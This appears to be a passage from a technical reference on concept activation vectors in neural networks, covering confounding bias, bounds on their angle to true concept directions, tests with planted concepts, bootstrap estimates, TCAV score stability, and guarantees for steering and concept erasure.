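The importance scores from CAVs stayed high throughout and did not rise steadily, possibly because only melanoma pictures had the mark. Melanoma's share would then have differed greatly between pictures with and without the mark, even at the lowest correlation. A small correlation between labels therefore doesn't guarantee a small ρ.

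Rane and colleagues measure the importance of concepts rather than their direction, so their results do not bound the angle between a concept activation vector and the true concept direction. But their method does report the share of variance that the listed concepts do not explain. A large share may indicate a missing concept, but it can also come from a concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

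Another proposal is to force the CAVs of different concepts to be perpendicular. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty for this and get nearly perpendicular CAVs with little loss in AUC, but a high AUC can't show whether the true directions are perpendicular. The penalty helps if they are and confounding has pulled the CAVs together. If two true directions are 60° apart and the CAVs are correct, however, turning both CAVs equally until they are perpendicular puts each one off by 15°. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives toxicity and sentiment as an example of concepts that may be inherently entangled, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment.

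Comparing CAVs trained on several datasets with different confounders is a way to check for these errors without identifying the confounders. If the errors in the CAVs are perpendicular to v and to each other, and equally large relative to v, each CAV's cosine with v is the square root of the cosine between any two CAVs. For the mean cosine of 0.087 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, this gives a cosine with v of roughly 0.29, or an angle of 73°. Under the same assumptions, averaging four CAVs that are each 26.6° from v gives one that is 14° from v. But if striped clothing dominates every dataset, the CAVs can be close to each other and share the same error.

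### Reporting the angle for an assumed imbalance

When the analyst can't bound ρ, a sensitivity analysis can show how the conclusion depends on ρ. The version here was derived for this reference. The table gives the floor for several imbalances, ignoring sampling error.

| Imbalance ρ | Equally strong, perpendicular confounder | Equally strong, worst direction | Twice as strong, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
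| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 11.3° |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 11.5° | 21.8° |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 17.5° | 31.0° |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 30.0° | 45.0° |

The analyst adds the sampling error to these figures. With 1,580 examples per group in the 768-dimensional example, the guaranteed angle is about 20° without confounding and about 37° if an equally strong perpendicular confounder has ρ = 0.3. The analyst can also report the imbalance at which the floor alone reaches a chosen limit. The floor reaches 20° when an equally strong perpendicular confounder is 36 percentage points more common in the concept set.

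Measured differences between datasets help show whether such an imbalance is plausible. If the concept pictures came from Pascal and the references from ADE20k, and each set contained dogs at its dataset's usual rate, ρ for dogs would be 0.115. If the dog direction were as strong as the concept direction and perpendicular to it, the minimum error would then be 6.6°, however many examples were used.

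For a named confounder, the calculation can use the actual network instead of an assumed strength and direction. The analyst estimates u with a second difference of means, subtracts ρu from the original CAV c before scaling it to unit length, and reports the angle between c and c − ρu for a range of ρ. This works even if the estimate of u is itself confounded by stripes. If it converges to u + ρ′v, then

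(v + ρu) − ρ(u + ρ′v) = (1 − ρρ′)v

which still points along v when ρρ′ is below 1. A third concept that contaminates either estimate would spoil this cancellation, and a confounder that nobody has thought of remains covered only by the assumed values in the table.

### Defining a CAV by its examples

One could argue that confounding causes an error only if the concept is defined separately from the examples. If "striped" means whatever distinguishes one set of photographs from the other, the target is the population difference of means, and the sampling bounds are enough to guarantee closeness. Ramaswamy and colleagues take a related position when they conclude that concept-based explanations apply only to images from the distribution used to produce the explanations.

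This definition is consistent, and it is enough for an analyst who wants to know how a network separates two particular collections. However, it does not support the claim that the direction represents stripes rather than sunlight. A developer who wants to know whether a melanoma classifier relies on rulers needs that kind of claim, because a fix for rulers may not address other features of the same photographs. Under this definition, a CAV for "rock" from ADE20k and one from Pascal can also both be exactly right while being almost perpendicular.

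## Testing a bound where the true direction is known

A bound on the angle between a CAV and v can fail because the proof has a mistake or because real activations violate its assumptions. Testing the bound requires a concept with a known direction, usually one the tester has planted. For example, the tester can print a timestamp on any picture, and so can make as many concept examples as the test needs.

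1. Plant the concept and compute a reference direction from pictures set aside for this purpose. If the same pictures also go into the CAV, the two vectors share sampling error and look closer than they are.
2. Draw new concept and reference sets of a chosen size, estimate the CAV, and calculate the bound using only what an analyst would know.
3. Check whether the actual angle exceeds the bound, and repeat a few hundred times.
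4. Do all of this at several sample sizes.

A valid 95% bound should fail in at most 10 of 200 repetitions on average, and it would fail 17 or more times less than 3% of the time. Statisticians check confidence intervals the same way. *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026), for instance, compares methods by the share of simulations in which the interval misses the true coefficient.

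The tester should also record how far the bound lies above the actual angles. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and 50 examples per group, the guaranteed angle is 67.5°, but 95% of actual angles are below about 64°. The bound would fail less than once in a thousand repetitions, so it is valid but slightly loose.

The test needs several sample sizes because a large sampling error can hide a bias. In the earlier example, where a confounder is 30 percentage points more common in the concept set, a bound that ignores the confounder still passes with 50 examples per group. With 1,580 per group, the bound is 20° but the typical angle is 24°, so the bound fails almost every time.

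### Planted concepts in three image datasets

The most extensive comparison of CAVs with planted concepts is by Pahde and colleagues, in the version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used three datasets:

- **ISIC2019** has 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight classes. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images, which encouraged the networks to use the timestamp as a shortcut.
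- **Pediatric Bone Age** has 12,611 X-rays of hands, which they sorted into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group, so this concept has no particular location in the image.
- **FunnyBirds** generates artificial birds from parts. They defined ten classes, each by a single part such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random. There were 500 training and 100 test images per class.

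They fine-tuned networks pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. The layer-by-layer comparison covers VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2, but omits ResNet50 for FunnyBirds.

For each test image, they made a pair with and without the concept and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that image:

hᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)

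In FunnyBirds, they removed the concept by replacing the defining part with a random alternative. The alignment of a CAV c is its average cosine with these shifts:

alignment = average over i of cos(c, hᵢ)

They also measured how well each CAV separated images with the concept from images without it, using the AUC of the score c · a(x).

Pattern-CAVs aligned significantly better with the true direction than filter-CAVs from support vector machines in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the filter-CAVs had higher AUC. The same trends held for the other networks and for filter-CAVs from lasso, logistic and ridge regression. Pahde and colleagues plot the cosines as curves over the layers, so the comparison shows which method is closer more clearly than it shows the difference in degrees.

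After Pahde and colleagues tuned the filter-CAVs' settings on a validation set, most of the filter-CAVs were over 90% accurate on unseen FunnyBirds images. An analyst who chose between the two methods by AUC would therefore have picked the one further from the measured shift.

Feature scaling explains part of the gap, since dividing each unit by its maximum brought filter-CAVs closer to the measured shifts. Pahde and colleagues also tried centring the activations, with and without rescaling, but pattern-CAVs were still closer in every case. In VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, filter-CAV entries also deviated more from the true direction in units with higher variance, while pattern-CAV entries did not.

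Two further tests used timestamped images and the penultimate layer of VGG16. As the number of timestamped images fell, pattern-CAVs stayed more precise than filter-CAVs. As Pahde and colleagues labelled more clean images as timestamped, the filter-CAVs quickly became less accurate while the pattern-CAVs stayed accurate. This agrees with the earlier calculation that random labelling errors shorten a difference of means without changing its direction.

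### What the paired reference favours

The alignment score of Pahde and colleagues is not the cosine of the angle to a single direction. Let L be the earlier measure of whether a concept has a single direction, which is the length of the average shift after scaling every hᵢ to length 1. Then

alignment = L · cos(angle between c and the average)

No CAV can score above L, which is below 1 whenever the shifts differ between images. If L is 0.6, a CAV that scores 0.48 has a cosine of 0.8 with the average direction. The angle between them is 37°, whereas treating the score itself as the cosine would give 61°.

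In FunnyBirds, L can fall well below 1 even in a simple network. If a layer represents four beaks by perpendicular directions of equal length, replacing one beak with a random one of the other three can produce three different shifts, and L is 0.82. A perfect CAV would then appear to be 35° off. Dividing every score by L corrects this without changing which method ranks first.

A more serious objection is that the reference is itself an average of activation differences. If the tester adds the mark to randomly chosen images, the difference of means converges to the average paired shift by definition. A pattern-CAV is therefore almost certain to do well in this comparison, given enough examples. A filter-CAV converges to a different vector unless the noise has a special form, as the earlier analysis of its bias showed.

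*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the normal to a separating plane from the shift between paired activations. Pahde and colleagues score both kinds of CAV against the shift, citing TCAV's premise that moving along a CAV corresponds to adding the concept to the input. This is a reasonable choice of v. Their results are good evidence that the bias of filter-CAVs is considerable in real networks but can't show that the paired shift is the direction a network uses.

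Other reference directions can favour the filter. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares CAVs with "ground-truth" directions obtained by training on the full labelled dataset. If both come from classifiers, they share the same bias, so a high cosine similarity mainly shows that a small sample gives a similar direction to a large one.

Agreement between estimators has the same weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes that predict whether a state from a language model's reasoning leads to the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other (73° and 77°), so the gap between filters and patterns is large in language models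 too. Converting a filter to a pattern is largely another way of calculating the difference of means, so the 0.99 isn't independent support for the pattern.

### Independent references

An independent test needs a direction that doesn't come from averaging activations or training a classifier. The simplest way to get one is to build a toy model with chosen directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a suitable method for generating the data, though it uses the data to train sparse autoencoders. The method gives 512 features random directions in 256 dimensions and activates about five of them per example. Some features tend to occur together, so a CAV test on this data would include confounding as well as noise.

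Tests against a known direction have to keep the sign of the cosine. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches learned directions to planted ones by absolute cosine, so a feature and its exact opposite count as equally good matches. In one check, the learned direction pointed opposite to the planted one, and an intervention that ignored the sign had a measured effect of exactly zero. For a CAV, a cosine of −0.9 means an error of 154°, but using the absolute value would give 26°.

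Another source of known directions is a network compiled from a known program. Tracr compiles programs written in a small language, RASP, into transformers and labels the coordinates that hold each program variable. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to build networks that detect the letter pair "ab", and tests them on all 30 sequences of "a" and "b" with up to four letters, which contain 98 positions in total.

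Applying CAVs to this task gives a result opposite to that of Pahde and colleagues. The calculation was made for this reference. Suppose a layer has three coordinates, each 0 or 1, for "the previous letter is a", "the current letter is b" and "both". Let v be the third coordinate. It equals 1 at 17 of the 98 positions. The other two coordinates are also 1 at those positions, but their averages at the remaining 81 are only 0.21 and 0.40. The difference of means is therefore

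(0.79, 0.60, 1)

which is 45° from v, although the data is complete and there is no sampling error. An unpenalised least-squares classifier gives (0, 0, 1), which is exactly right.

Edited pairs don't help here, because changing the previous letter from "b" to "a" switches on the first coordinate along with the third, so that shift is also 45° from v. When a concept is built from simpler ones, any edit of the input that changes it also changes at least one of the simpler concepts.

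A probe can also find a concept that a layer of the compiled network doesn't yet represent. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) compares the full set of compiler variables with a restricted set that lacks the completed "ab" detector. The restricted set has only the first two coordinates, whose sum exceeds 1.5 exactly when both are 1, so a linear probe can detect the pair perfectly even though the layer has no variable for it.

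### Measured causal effects

The coordinates of a trained network aren't labelled, so a tester has to intervene on the network to find out which directions it uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from randomly initialised networks, so successfully predicting a property doesn't show that the network uses it.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared the directions found by probes with those found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS takes the component of one input's activation along a direction, copies it into another input's activation, and adjusts the direction until the output changes as it should. Their first network was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The correct output for every belief about the hidden state is known,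 so they could check the effect of an intervention exactly. Beliefs about three states have two degrees of freedom, so each method finds a plane. The table gives the larger of the two angles between the planes.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervention | Angle to the DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
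| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decoded the belief by far the most accurately, but it was almost perpendicular to the plane that controls the output. The data included every sequence of up to eight symbols, so the large angle comes from bias, not sampling error. The probe relied on directions with almost a billion times less variance than those found by DAS, and at that ratio the earlier Kantorovich bound allows an angle of nearly 90°.

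Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts to look for the direction in Llama-2-7B that represents a person's year of birth. Intervening along the unpenalised probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The error fell to 7.1 with the ridge regression direction and to 6.4 with the DAS direction.

This reference doesn't automatically favour the difference of means, which ridge regression approaches for binary labels as the penalty grows. In both networks, interventions became more accurate as the penalty increased, but only up to a point, so the best direction was somewhere between the two kinds of CAV. However, Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error, so the agreement with DAS is partly due to that choice.

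The causal reference is also imprecise. In the small transformer, the ridge and DAS planes were 29° apart but had almost the same intervention error, so these interventions alone can't test a bound of 20°. Fabien's results in GPT-J were somewhat more encouraging. At one layer, the gender directions closer to the one optimised for the copying test did better on that test, which Fabien took as weak evidence that there is a single good direction.

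A large effect on the output doesn't show that the angle is small either. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a probe for truth changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 sparse-autoencoder features best aligned with that direction changed it on 6.8%, and removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed it on 12.1%. A test of a bound on the angle therefore has to measure the angle itself.

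### What cosine to expect by chance

In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero, and a random direction would reach it less than once in a quadrillion attempts. But a CAV with that cosine is still 73° from v, and only 9% of its squared length lies along v. An angle of 20° requires a cosine of 0.94.

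A significance test of the cosine can show that a CAV is closer to v than a random direction would be, which is much weaker than showing that it is close to v. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a similar example for predictive accuracy. In one small language model, a direction predicted the model's behaviour significantly better than a shuffled-label baseline, but removing the direction had no effect on that behaviour.

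The value 1/√d can also be too low as a chance level, because it holds only if all directions are equally likely. Activations often vary mainly in a small part of the space. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If CAVs for unrelated concepts lie mostly in 100 dimensions, their typical cosine is about 0.1 rather than 0.011. Repeatedly shuffling the concept labels, recomputing the CAV and measuring its cosine with the reference direction gives a more realistic baseline.

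To compare probe weights, the same paper multiplies by the covariance of the activations before taking the cosine, which ignores differences in directions where the activations barely vary. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is a good measure of whether two probes make similar predictions, but it doesn't measure the angle between them in the network's own coordinates.

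### What a bootstrap can estimate

The true direction of a natural concept is unknown, but an analyst can still estimate the CAV's sampling error with a bootstrap. The bootstrap treats the examples as the population, draws new sets from them with replacement, and recomputes the CAV on each set to measure how much it changes. *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres* (2025) uses a bootstrap to construct confidence sets for an average direction.

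In high dimensions, the angles between the resampled CAVs and the original one badly understate the original's angle from v. In the 768-dimensional example with 50 examples per group, the resampled CAVs are typically about 41° from the original, while the original is 62° from v. The noise makes the original CAV about twice as long as v, so new noise of the same size turns it less than the original noise turned v.

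For a difference of means, the analyst can correct this with the following adjustment, derived for this reference from the earlier formula for estimating alignment.

1. Resample the concept and reference sets at their original sizes. If the examples include several crops of one photograph, resample whole photographs.
2. Compute the difference of means c* without scaling it to length 1, and repeat about 1,000 times.
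3. Let T be the average of ‖c* − c‖², where c is the original difference of means.
4. Report √(1 − T/‖c‖²) as the estimated alignment. If T is at least as large as ‖c‖², the examples don't establish a direction.

In the example, ‖c‖² is about 39.7 and T is about 30, which gives an alignment close to the correct 0.48. Allowing for random variation in ‖c‖² gives a rough 95% interval of 57° to 68° for the angle. The condition in step 4 corresponds to a typical bootstrap angle of 45° or more.

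The correction doesn't apply to filter-CAVs, because a classifier's error isn't a simple average of noise. Each resampled set also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which can change the boundary considerably. Before relying on a bootstrap interval for a filter-CAV, an analyst should use planted concepts to check how often such intervals contain the true angle.

The bootstrap also has to resample both the concept examples and the reference examples. If it resamples only the reference examples, it holds the concept examples fixed, as Wenkmann and Garreau do, and would miss half of the squared error in this case.

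Comparing a vector from a small sample with one from a larger sample also measures sampling error, but slightly understates it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from 100 samples had a cosine above 0.9 with a 500-sample reference vector on most of 36 datasets. If the 100 samples were drawn from the same 500, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited samples would give.

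Bootstrapping within one collection cannot detect a bias that the whole collection shares. If every striped picture was taken in sunlight, every resampled striped picture was too. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes for object orientation on two kinds of data and found a cosine of at most 0.20 between the resulting directions. If the true direction is the same for both probes, at least one of them is 39° or more away from it. Resampling within either dataset could still give a narrow interval around the wrong direction. An analst with several independent sources can resample whole sources to account for the differences between them, but this still cannot detect an error that all the sources share.

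## What an error in direction does to TCAV scores, steering and erasure

How close a CAV must be to the true concept direction depends on how it is used. A TCAV score depends only on the signs of concept sensitivities, while steering adds the CAV to activations and erasure removes its direction from them. For some of these uses, a guarantee is possible without bounding the angle between the CAV and the true direction.

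### When the sign of a sensitivity is safe

Write g for the gradient of the class score at one input, and let c and v both have length 1, with an angle θ between them. The true concept sensitivity is g · v and the estimated one is g · c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|g·c − g·v| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖c − v‖ = 2‖g‖ sin(θ/2)

because the tips of two unit vectors at angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. An error of 20° can therefore change the sensitivity by up to 35% of the gradient's length.

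The sensitivity is zero when the gradient g lies in the hyperplane perpendicular to v. Let m be the angle between g and this hyperplane, so that sin m = |cos(g, v)|. The sensitivity keeps its sign whenever θ is smaller than m. If g · v is positive, for example, g is 90° − m from v and c is θ from v, so by the triangle inequality g is less than 90° from c. The limit on θ cannot be raised, because turning v away from g by exactly m gives a CAV with zero sensitivity.

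In a layer with 768 units, if a gradient's cosine with v is at the chance level of 0.036, an error of just over 2° in v can flip the sign of the directional derivative. A 20° bound on the error guarantees the sign only for inputs whose gradients have an absolute cosine above 0.34 with v.

Sampling error usually does less harm than this worst case because it points in a random direction. If all directions at right angles to v are equally likely, the probability of a wrong sign is about

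Φ( −√d · |cos(g, v)| / tan θ )

The table applies both formulas, which were derived for this reference, to a layer with 768 units.

| Cosine between gradient and v | Largest angle at which the sign is safe | Chance of a wrong sign, random error of 20° | Chance of a wrong sign, random error of 62° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 2.1° | 0.3% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | under 0.001% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

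Only the second column applies to confounding, because the errors it produces aren't random. The sign can also be wrong for many pictures at once. If the remaining layers are linear, every zebra picture has the same gradient, so a CAV that gives the wrong sign for one picture gives it for all of them, and the TCAV score moves from 1 to 0.

### Guaranteeing a TCAV score

The sign argument also works with c and v exchanged, so a bound on θ gives a range for the true TCAV score. An input's sensitivity along v is positive if cos(g, c) is above sin θ and negative if it is below −sin θ. Suppose θ is at most 20°, so sin θ is at most about 0.34. If 180 of 200 zebra pictures have positive estimated sensitivities, but only 60 have a cosine above 0.34 and none has one below −0.34, the reported score is 0.90, but the true score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.

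A difference of means allows a much sharper test that doesn't use the angle. Before normalisation, g · c is the average of g · a over the concept set minus its average over the reference set. An ordinary two-sample t-test on the values of g · a therefore gives a confidence interval for g · v, and the other 767 dimensions don't affect it.

In the earlier case with 50 examples per group and a v of length 3, g · c has a standard error of 0.2 for a gradient of length 1. A sensitivity is then nearly always significant if the gradient's cosine with v is at least 0.26. The angle bound for the same data is 67.5°, which guarantees the correct sign only for gradients whose cosine with v is above 0.92. Testing 200 pictures at once requires a stricter threshold, but a Bonferroni correction raises the smallest significant estimate only from 0.39 to about 0.73.

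This test requires gradients from pictures outside the concept and reference sets, and it covers only sampling error. If sunlight is more common in the concept set than in the reference set, the interval is for sensitivity to stripes plus some sunlight.

### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as the reference set size N grows, even though the variance of the CAV keeps shrinking. For logistic regression in the earlier of two CLIP layers, their fitted curve for the score's variance is 0.103/N + 0.0007, so the constant makes up about two thirds of the variance at N = 300. For the hinge loss in the later layer, the curve is 0.223/N + 0.0183, so at N = 300 the constant makes up almost all the variance and the score's standard deviation is still 0.14.

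Their explanation, which they call an intuition, is that some inputs have sensitivities at or near zero, whose signs flip easily. Several of these signs can flip together, so the flips don't average out.

Their own result on sensitivities makes it possible to check whether "near zero" is enough. They prove that √N times the error in an input's sensitivity approaches a normal distribution with some variance V. If the limiting sensitivity is S∞, the probability of the opposite sign is about

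Φ( −√N · |S∞| / √V )

The probability of a wrong sign goes to zero for any nonzero S∞. The sign stays noisy for longer when S∞ is near zero, but by N = 4V/S∞² it is wrong only about 2% of the time. A class contains finitely many test inputs, so a permanent plateau requires at least one whose limiting sensitivity is exactly zero. That input's gradient must be nonzero, because an input with zero gradient has zero sensitivity in every run, so its sign never changes.

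A model that ignores a concept can plausibly have a sensitivity of exactly zero to it. Pahde and colleagues built a toy case with a linear model whose weights are (1, −1) and a concept that shifts activations along (1, 1). The true sensitivity is zero, so the TCAV score should be neutral. When they rotated a distractor, the sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero, while the one measured with the filter-CAV depended on the rotation. With finite samples, however, even a pattern-CAV is slightly off, and because the model is linear, the measured sensitivity has the same sign for every input. If each run uses new concept and reference examples, its score is therefore 0 or 1 at any sample size.

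If the concept set is fixed, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, noise in its mean usually makes S∞ slightly different from zero. The sign eventually settles, but whether it ends up positive or negative depends on which concept examples the analyst collected. Experiments that stop at N = 300 can't distinguish this slow settling from a permanent plateau.

### Averaging over several runs

To get a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing R random examples into many separate sets of modest size (s sets of R/s examples each), computing a score from each, and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. With 2,000 random images, they found that the variance fell as they increased s.

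Averaging runs with smaller reference sets can also move the expected score towards 0.5, because the sign of the estimated sensitivity is noisier in each run. Suppose all zebra pictures have the same gradient and their sensitivity is positive, but only one standard error above zero with 2,000 references. A single run then gives a score of 1 with probability 84% and 0 otherwise. With 100 runs of 20 references each, the sensitivity is only a tenth of a standard error above zero, so each run gives 1 with probability 54%. The average score is about 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This average is much more stable than the score from one run with 2,000 references, but its mean squared error relative to the limiting score of 1 is larger, at 0.21 compared with 0.16.

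Averaging the sensitivities before taking their signs avoids this problem. For a difference of means, this gives the same result as one run with all the references. Neither kind of averaging reduces the error from the concept examples, because every run uses the same examples.

### TCAV and shortcut removal with planted concepts

Pahde and colleagues tested whether better alignment improves TCAV scores on FunnyBirds, where the network has to rely on each class's defining part. They measured how far each score was from the neutral value of 0.5, so the best possible result was a distance of 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but filter-CAVs did not. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached it. Pahde and colleagues suggest this is because ResNet18's sensitivity is spread over the whole image, so noise at irrelevant positions affects the total less.

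This measure ignores the direction of the effect, so a CAV that gave every picture the wrong sign would also get a perfect result. For some pictures of birds with the defining wing, noise in VGG16's filter-CAV did produce the wrong sign, making the total sensitivity negative. A significance test did not distinguish the methods either, because nearly all the scores differed significantly from 0.5 for every type of CAV.

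Shortcut removal needs a more accurate direction. Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC, which adds a penalty of (g · c)² during retraining, where g is the gradient and c is the CAV. Even if training brings g · c to zero, the cosine between g and the true concept direction v can still be as large as sin θ, where θ is the angle between c and v. For a CAV that is 20° off, this limit is 0.34.

Using different CAVs, they corrected the networks trained on the timestamped melanoma images and then measured accuracy on test images that all had timestamps.

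| Network | Uncorrected | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The pattern-CAV did best in every network, but its lead over logistic regression ranged from one to 32 percentage points. In VGG16, it also reduced the timestamp's share of the prediction, as measured by a separate attribution method, from 62% to 26%. Logistic regression reduced it to 54%.

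A wrong direction can also damage features that the network needs. When VGG16 had learned to use brightness as a shortcut in hand X-rays, correcting it with the support vector machine's direction lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 78% to 69%, while correcting it with the pattern-CAV left accuracy at 78%.

Better alignment often helped, but it did not guarantee that the shortcut was gone. For real band-aids in skin images, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy, which Pahde and colleagues attribute partly to the small effect of band-aids on two of the networks. They also measured TCAV scores along the paired shift after correction. For timestamps in VGG16, logistic regression left the score 0.07 from neutral and the pattern-CAV left it 0.10 away. In the Vision Transformer, the pattern-CAV left the score as far from neutral as it was without correction.

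### A worst-case guarantee for steering

A blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proves a guarantee for steering that doesn't require knowing v. The analyst has labels for a concept such as truth, but the labels may contain mistakes, and the model may use a related concept instead. The post assumes that some linear function of the activation reads the model's own concept:

η(a) = β · a + α

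The analyst knows neither β nor α. The only assumption about them is that η predicts the analyst's labels better than any constant guess. EleutherAI calls such a predictor admissible. The loss used for this comparison must be convex, and raising the score must never increase the loss on a positive example or reduce it on a negative one. Logistic and hinge losses meet both conditions.

Let Δ be the population difference of means for the analyst's labels. The first theorem is that every admissible predictor has β · Δ > 0. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

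1. If β · Δ ≤ 0, the average score of the positive examples is no higher than that of the negative examples.
2. Replacing every score by the average for its group can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex.
3. Replacing both group averages by the overall average can't increase it either, because this raises or preserves the positive group's score and lowers or preserves the negative group's.
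4. The result is a constant guess, so η was no better than a constant guess and was not admissible.

Steering adds t·u to the activation, where u has length 1 and t is positive, and this changes η by t(β · u). If u points along Δ, the change is positive for every admissible predictor, whichever concept the model uses. If u points in any other direction, some β has a positive dot product with Δ and a negative one with u. A second theorem shows that rescaling this β and choosing a suitable α makes the predictor admissible, so steering along u would lower η for that predictor. The difference of means is therefore the only steering direction that raises η for every admissible predictor.

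The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. Mixing an admissible predictor with the best constant guess gives another admissible predictor with a smaller β, so the guaranteed minimum effect is zero. The guarantee also applies only to η, and the model's output depends on how later layers use it.

The theorem also doesn't limit the angle between Δ and v. A predictor of sunlight is admissible too if it beats a constant guess on the label "striped", and steering along Δ then raises its output as well as that of the stripe predictor. The theorem is therefore useful to an analyst who wants some effect on whatever concept the model has, but not to one who wants to change only stripes.

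With a finite sample, the sign-safety condition applies again, with β in place of the gradient. If the estimated CAV is at an angle θ from Δ, the edit is certain to work only for predictors whose β has a cosine with Δ greater than sin θ.

### Mean differences and probe weights in steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested steering along the whole range of directions between a classifier's direction and the difference of means, Δ. Ridge regression produces these directions, which have the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance within each group. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly on truthfulness and sentiment.

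Stronger steering usually has more effect, so directions were compared at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. For both concepts and all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, counting cases where the ranges of near-best directions for steering and probing coincided.

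The difference of means was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Emneby and colleagues had also found that intervention worked best at an intermediate penalty. These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem, because a direction that is safe for every admissible predictor may not be the best one for the predictor a particular model uses. As EleutherAI notes, if β were known, the most effective push of a given length would be along β.

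The best steering direction also depends on how the analyst measures side effects. For a small push p, the change in predictions that Sadeghi and Becker measure is approximately ½pᵀFp for some matrix F. If F is invertible and g is the gradient of the desired output, the most effective push at a fixed side effect points along F⁻¹g. This formula, derived for this reference, does not contain v, so even a CAV exactly equal to v may not be the best steering vector.

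Even within one dataset, a direction can steer well but detect the concept poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows a case in which positive and negative activations overlap considerably along the difference of means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. Poor separation along a CAV is therefore not enough reason to steer with probe weights instead.

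The effect of steering can also vary greatly between inputs. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent, but by only 2–5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer.

### Erasing a concept

LEACE, an erasure method from an earlier EleutherAI paper, comes with an exact guarantee that neutralising the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about a binary concept. This follows from the two theorems about admissible predictors. If an edit makes the group means equal, β · Δ is zero for every β, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. Some linear predictor will beat it as long as the means still differ.

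Projecting Δ out of every activation makes the means equal, but it can change the activations more than necessary. Suppose instead that the edit subtracts a multiple of Δ that depends linearly on the activation. The version with the smallest average squared change is

a′ = a − [ w · (a − ā) / (w · Δ) ] Δ,  with w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where ā is the overall mean activation. This formula follows from minimising the variance of the multiple, and it uses both kinds of CAV. The filter w measures how much of the concept to remove, and the pattern Δ gives the direction in which to remove it.

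The guarantee applies to the population whose means the edit equalises. If an analyst estimates Δ from a small sample, the edit equalises the means of that sample, so a test on the same examples would show perfect erasure. On new examples, projecting out a CAV at an angle θ from v leaves a shift sin θ times as long as v. The table compares this with steering. The last column uses the 768-dimensional example, where the best linear classifier is 93% accurate before erasure.

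| Angle between CAV and v | Share of a steering push along v | Share of the concept's shift left after projection | Best linear accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 99.6% | 9% | 55% |
| 20° | 94% | 34% | 70% |
| 45° | 71% | 71% | 86% |
| 62° | 47% | 88% | 91% |

A 20° error in the concept vector barely weakens steering, but erasing that vector leaves a third of the concept's shift in place. With 50 examples per group, the typical error is 62°, and erasure lowers the best accuracy a classifier can reach at detecting the concept only from 93% to 91%.

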